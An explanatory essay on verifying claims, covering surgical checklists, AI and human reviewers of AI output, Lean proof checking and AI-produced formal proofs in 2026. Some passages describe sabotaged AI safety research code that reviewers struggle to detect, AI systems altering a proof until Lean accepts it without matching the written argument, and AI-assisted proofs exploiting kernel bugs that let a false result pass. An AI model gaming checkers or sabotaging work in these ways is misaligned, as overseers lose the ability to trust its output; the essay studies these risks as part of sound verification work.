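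Perhaps the Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported very high compliance, but a team can tick every box without having the conversation the boxes are meant to prompt. The hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' study had volunteered and trained their staff, whereas Ontario's were following a provincial requirement. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, so there may have been fewer preventable deaths. But the earlier study had no comparison group, so other improvements, or staff knowing that researchers were watching, may account for some of its success.

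The two studies suggest that a checklist can help when a team uses it to look for problems, but that requiring one is not enough. A hospital could find out whether its teams do this by watching some operations instead of counting completed forms.

### Models that review AI output

AI systems produce so much text and code that developers would like other AI systems to check it. Asking a model to review its own answer is like rereading your own work. The review may catch an arithmetic error, but it is unlikely to catch a false fact that the model learned in training. Models also tend to be more confident in an answer that appears to be their own.

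Checking an answer with a second model may not reveal a mistake, because both models may have learned the same false fact. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of many language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

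A checker built from the same model as the system it examines can share the fault it is supposed to find. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fornasiere and colleagues created this blind spot on purpose. They started with versions of the open model OLMo-2 that were fixated on either Italian food or military submarines. They turned each version into an "activation oracle", a checker that reads a model's internal activations and describes what it finds. Each oracle was good at detecting the other fixation but often missed its own. The same thing happened with 20 models that each had a secret word.

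Checking is even harder when there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

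The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost all the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, which is too large to rank the models reliably.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Anyone who uses a model as a judge should at least run each comparison in both orders and distrust a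 verdict that changes.

The researchers were not reliable judges at first either. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time. Discussion didn't raise this overall figure, but it seems to have made their confidence more informative:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
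| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |

Some researchers had misread a proposal or didn't know about earlier work, and talking to a colleague could reveal this. In other cases they disagreed about how well a technique would work or how important the problem was. The 68% is based on only 65 comparisons, so the improvement is uncertain. Agreement also doesn't prove that either researcher was right.

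When *TASTE* was announced on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. The objection is reasonable, and Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. But a busy reviewer may not spend more than ten minutes on a proposal either.

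### People who review AI output

Human reviewers who get help from a model don't necessarily do better than a model alone. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports a test on 11 sabotaged sets of AI safety research code. The best AI reviewer had an AUC of 0.77 for telling sabotaged code from honest code, where 0.5 is chance. People assisted by a model scored slightly lower. If people mostly follow the model's suggestions, they are not an independent check.

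The amount of material is often a bigger problem. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends limiting an inspection to about two hours and 200 lines of code, because people find fewer errors when they read faster. If AI agents write 10,000 lines in a day, one person would need 50 such sessions, or 100 hours, to inspect them, and a team of three would need 300 hours in total. RAND describes the same dilemma in grading AI systems' answers, where experts are slow and expensive, but AI judges can be biased and disagree with the experts, especially in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields.

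A reviewer who can't read everything and reads only what looks suspicious may miss most of the errors. Panko points out that ordinary formulas can contain more errors in total than complicated ones because there are so many more of them. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 formulas look complicated and 10% of those are wrong, while 2% of the other 950 are wrong. The complicated formulas then contain five errors and the ordinary ones 19.

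Reviewers are safer starting with the parts where an error would do the most harm, such as code that handles payments or deletes data, and then reading a random sample of the rest. They can use the sample to judge whether the remaining work is good enough to accept. For example, if a reviewer who catches about half of all errors finds four in 200 randomly chosen lines, those lines probably contained about eight. At the same rate, another 9,800 lines would contain about 390. Correcting only the four would leave almost all the errors in place, so the reviewer should send the whole batch back.

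## Formal checks and what they leave unchecked

Human and AI reviewers can share a blind spot with the source they are checking. Some claims can instead be checked formally, by applying fixed rules that require no judgment, usually on a computer. The result is the same whoever made the claim and however sure they were.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. If they try the prime numbers in order, they succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Anyone told the answer "83 times 97" can confirm it with a single multiplication.

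Finding the factors of a large number is far harder than checking them. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and Scientific American explains that someone who could find the primes could also break encryption based on them. PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number, which has 270 decimal digits, in September 2026. Checking the result requires multiplying two numbers of about 135 digits each. This would take about 18,000 single-digit multiplications by hand, but a computer does it in a fraction of a second.

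Readers can check the answer without trusting Weis or Claude. PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) prints in full one factor of the previous record number, RSA-260, so anyone can divide RSA-260 by it and confirm that there is no remainder. A wrong factor would leave a remainder however sure its finder was.

A check this easy and reliable is worth making on any answer that matters, but most claims are harder to check. The claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ covers infinitely many numbers, so no computer can try them all. It needs a proof, and experts may take months to check a long one. Proof checkers make checking a proof almost as mechanical as multiplication.

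### How a proof checker works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers usually do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is mathematicians' favourite program for this.

A user gives Lean a precise statement of the theorem and a proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from its rules, from theorems it has already accepted, or from its axioms, the basic assumptions it takes as given. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

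```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines state that if *a* and *b* are each twice a whole number, then *a* + *b* is too. The next two lines name those whole numbers *m* and *n*. The last line gives *m* + *n* as the whole number whose double is *a* + *b*, and justifies this by replacing *a* with 2*m* and *b* with 2*n*, then using the rule that 2(*m* + *n*) = 2*m* + 2*n*.

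Suppose a student writes, with complete assurance, "*a* is even, so *a* = 2*m*, and *b* is even, so *b* = 2*m*, and therefore *a* + *b* = 4*m*." This would make the sum of any two even numbers a multiple of four, which is false, since 2 + 4 = 6. The mistake is using the same letter for two different numbers, and a tired reader could miss it. Lean rejects the step *b* = 2*m* because the assumption about *b* provides only *b* = 2*n*, and no rule leads from one to the other.

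The student can't get past a gap in a proof by writing "clearly", because Lean's language has no equivalent. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* shows with the theorem that 2 = 2, but Lean then lists the gap among the theorem's unproved assumptions. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in a proof with plausible-sounding text, because they have no reputation to lose. Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, will reject such filler even though it may persuade a reader.

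Lean rejects correct arguments that skip a step as well as wrong ones, so a rejection doesn't show that the argument is wrong, let alone that the theorem is false. Acceptance is therefore much more informative.

Only the kernel has to be reliable. An AI system can search for a proof by any method, because the kernel checks the result. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) used a proof checker called HOL Light, whose kernel has a few hundred lines of code, ten rules of inference and three axioms. Experts can examine a program that short far more thoroughly than a proof with millions of lines.

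### Confident mathematicians

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Mathematicians had reason to be careful, because Hales had published counterexamples to a proof that Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed around 1990. Twelve referees spent years checking the new proof, which relied on huge computer calculations. In 2002 they reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't rule out an error. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that they became exhausted and quit.

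Hales was frustrated by the delay and started a project to check the proof by computer. The project took about 20 work-years and ended in 2014. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors, and the most significant error was in one of the hardest steps of the original argument. The conjecture was true, so Hales and the referees had been right to be confident in it. But the team had redesigned the proof to make it easier to formalise, so they couldn't say that the original version was free of errors.

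Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a false theorem with Mikhail Kapranov in 1991. Carlos Simpson contradicted it in 1998, but Voevodsky remained convinced for years that it was right. The Institute for Advanced Study's list of his papers, *Publications*, now carries a warning that the theorem is false and that the error is "probably" in the proof of one particular lemma, a smaller result used along the way. Simpson's work showed that some step had to be wrong but not which one, whereas a proof checker would have stopped at the faulty step.

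Voevodsky found another mistake while lecturing on a 1993 paper, as Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. A key lemma was wrong, although a weaker one was enough. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. According to a profile in Nautilus, Voevodsky said this was because people hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

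Nautilus counts two errors in about 60 papers. This is an excellent record, but readers couldn't tell from it which two papers to doubt. The mistakes frightened Voevodsky, who later developed new foundations for mathematics to make proofs easier to verify by computer. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* reports his view that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, and that more original ideas need more verification.

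In December 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, challenged people who formalise mathematics to verify a theorem he and Dustin Clausen had proved because, he wrote, he still had "some small lingering doubts". According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections. The team also used Lean as a guide to simplify the proof, although they didn't fully understand it.

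Neither man's confidence was a good guide in these cases, since Scholze doubted a theorem that was right and Voevodsky was certain of one that was wrong. But Scholze's doubt led to a check, while Voevodsky's certainty made one seem unnecessary. Routine formal checking would protect mathematicians from both kinds of misjudgment if it took little enough effort.

### Formal proofs by AI in 2026

Formally checking proofs became much easier in 2026, when AI systems began to translate long proofs into Lean. People no longer need to write Lean code themselves because AI can generate it (Computational Complexity, 2026).

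Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent about a year repairing it, partly with Richard Taylor. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. According to Anthropic's technical write-up, people sometimes suggested priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. The earlier project to check a proof of the Kepler conjecture by computer had taken about 20 work-years to produce half a million lines.

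In October the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof that the list of finite simple groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, written by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

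Most of the errors this exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Axiom also found 34 problems that were more noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages. The largest concerned a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026), the published proof was wrong but the theorem was true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues completed the classification by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

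So mathematicians had been right to trust the classification, but too sure of some of the arguments for it. This doesn't mean theorems in ordinary papers are as reliable. People have studied and used the classification for decades, so they had many chances to notice if it was false. Few papers get that much attention, and Voevodsky's false theorem stood for seven years before Simpson objected.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

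Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false, but Lean will still accept it as a meaningful statement.

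People would soon notice this slip, because nobody could prove the false statement. Slips that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If a faulty definition meant that no group counted as simple, any list of simple groups would be complete, even an empty one, and Lean would accept a short proof of this.

The classification's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list isn't missing a group, since the theorem would be false if it were. It is weaker evidence that the list has no extra entries, because a list with extra entries would still include every simple group. The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is much easier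 to trust. It is a few lines long, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that it matched the version in Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts have checked.

People can also misunderstand which theorem has been formally checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the main theorem in these cases, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might well have assumed it did.

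OpenAI later retracted three of the 722 papers because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, because three papers chosen at random would all lack it about one time in five.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may still contain mistakes. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI system translating an argument into Lean can change it until it passes Lean's check, which proves the theorem but doesn't verify the written proof.

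Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, used AI agents to compare parts of that proof with the papers it follows. Some intermediate results in the Lean proof were narrower than the published ones or used different definitions, but none of the differences revealed an error. Anyone relying on one of those published results should therefore read what Lean checked.

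### Axioms and faults in the checker

Every proof rests on axioms. Lean has three standard ones, and its manual recommends printing the axioms that a theorem uses. If any others appear, the theorem is only as sound as those extra assumptions. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three. The Kepler proof in HOL Light does rely on an extra assumption, which the team checked in a second program, Isabelle, and translated into HOL Light by hand. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project.

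The checker itself can also be faulty. The Collatz conjecture says that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, which Lean accepted. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The bug made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug being reported.

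The false disproof had also passed an independent checker called nanoda, because the version Kumar used had a different bug. Paulson (2026) writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But two days later de Moura reported that an AI system had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So de Moura seems right that a second checker is useful, provided people keep both up to date.

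A second checker gives less protection against AI systems than against honest mistakes. An honest mistake is unlikely to trigger bugs in both checkers, but an AI system that keeps trying until both accept its proof is searching for such bugs, whether or not anyone intended it to. Lean's manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. For these, it recommends writing the statement separately and using a tool called comparator to check that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

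In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a theorem because Lean has verified it is still basically an appeal to authority. This is true of anyone who hasn't studied the proof, but experts can inspect Lean and anyone can rerun it, which makes it very different from an author's assurance. Rerunning it may not be easy, though. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory checking the Fermat proof, and he finished on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him.

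### Software tests and type checkers

Most of the formal checks that programmers use every day cover much less than a proof does. A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. Suppose a program treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. It will pass a test of every year from 1901 to 2099 but get 2100 wrong, because years that end a century are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

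Tests also miss faults in code that they never run. The Kepler project found a bug in a program from the original proof. The original calculations never reached the faulty code, so their results were correct. But the bug made the program miss two cases in an early draft of the revised proof.

A type checker examines a program without running it and confirms that each part receives and returns the right kind of data. It could guarantee that the leap-year program takes a whole number and always answers "yes" or "no", but a program that answered "yes" for every year would also pass. Lean's kernel is a type checker too, with types detailed enough to express a whole theorem.

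A formal proof could show that the leap-year program meets its specification, the precise description of what it should do, for every year, but not that the specification is right. If the programmer believes that every fourth year is a leap year and writes that into the specification, Lean will accept a proof that the faulty program is correct. The same false belief would put wrong expected answers into an ordinary test. Someone other than the programmer should write or review the specification, ideally using awkward examples such as 1900 and 2000.

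### Forecasts, diagnoses and value judgments

Most claims people rely on don't follow from agreed axioms. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a recession next year can't prove it from today's facts, and the outcome won't show whether 70% was the right figure. A computer can detect inconsistent probabilities, such as those the national security officials gave, but consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong.

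Doctors can sometimes settle a diagnosis with a scan or a laboratory test. The results don't depend on how sure the doctor is, but they can be wrong, and some tests carry risks. Some conditions, such as migraine, have no definitive test, so doctors rely mainly on what patients tell them.

Value judgments are even harder to check. Suppose a hospital must choose between an expensive treatment for a few very sick children and a cheap one for thousands of adults with a milder illness. A proof checker could confirm that an adviser's recommendation follows from a stated principle, such as saving as many years of life as possible, but not that the hospital should adopt that principle. There may not even be a record of right and wrong answers, so the hospital has to examine the adviser's reasons.

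Many claims combine a part that a machine can check with a part that it can't. A financial adviser might say that £10,000 will grow to about £43,000 in 30 years at 5% a year. A calculator can confirm the arithmetic, but not that the investment will earn 5%. To decide how far to trust the 5%, a client needs to know how often the adviser's earlier forecasts came true, and whether the adviser was less sure of the ones that didn't.
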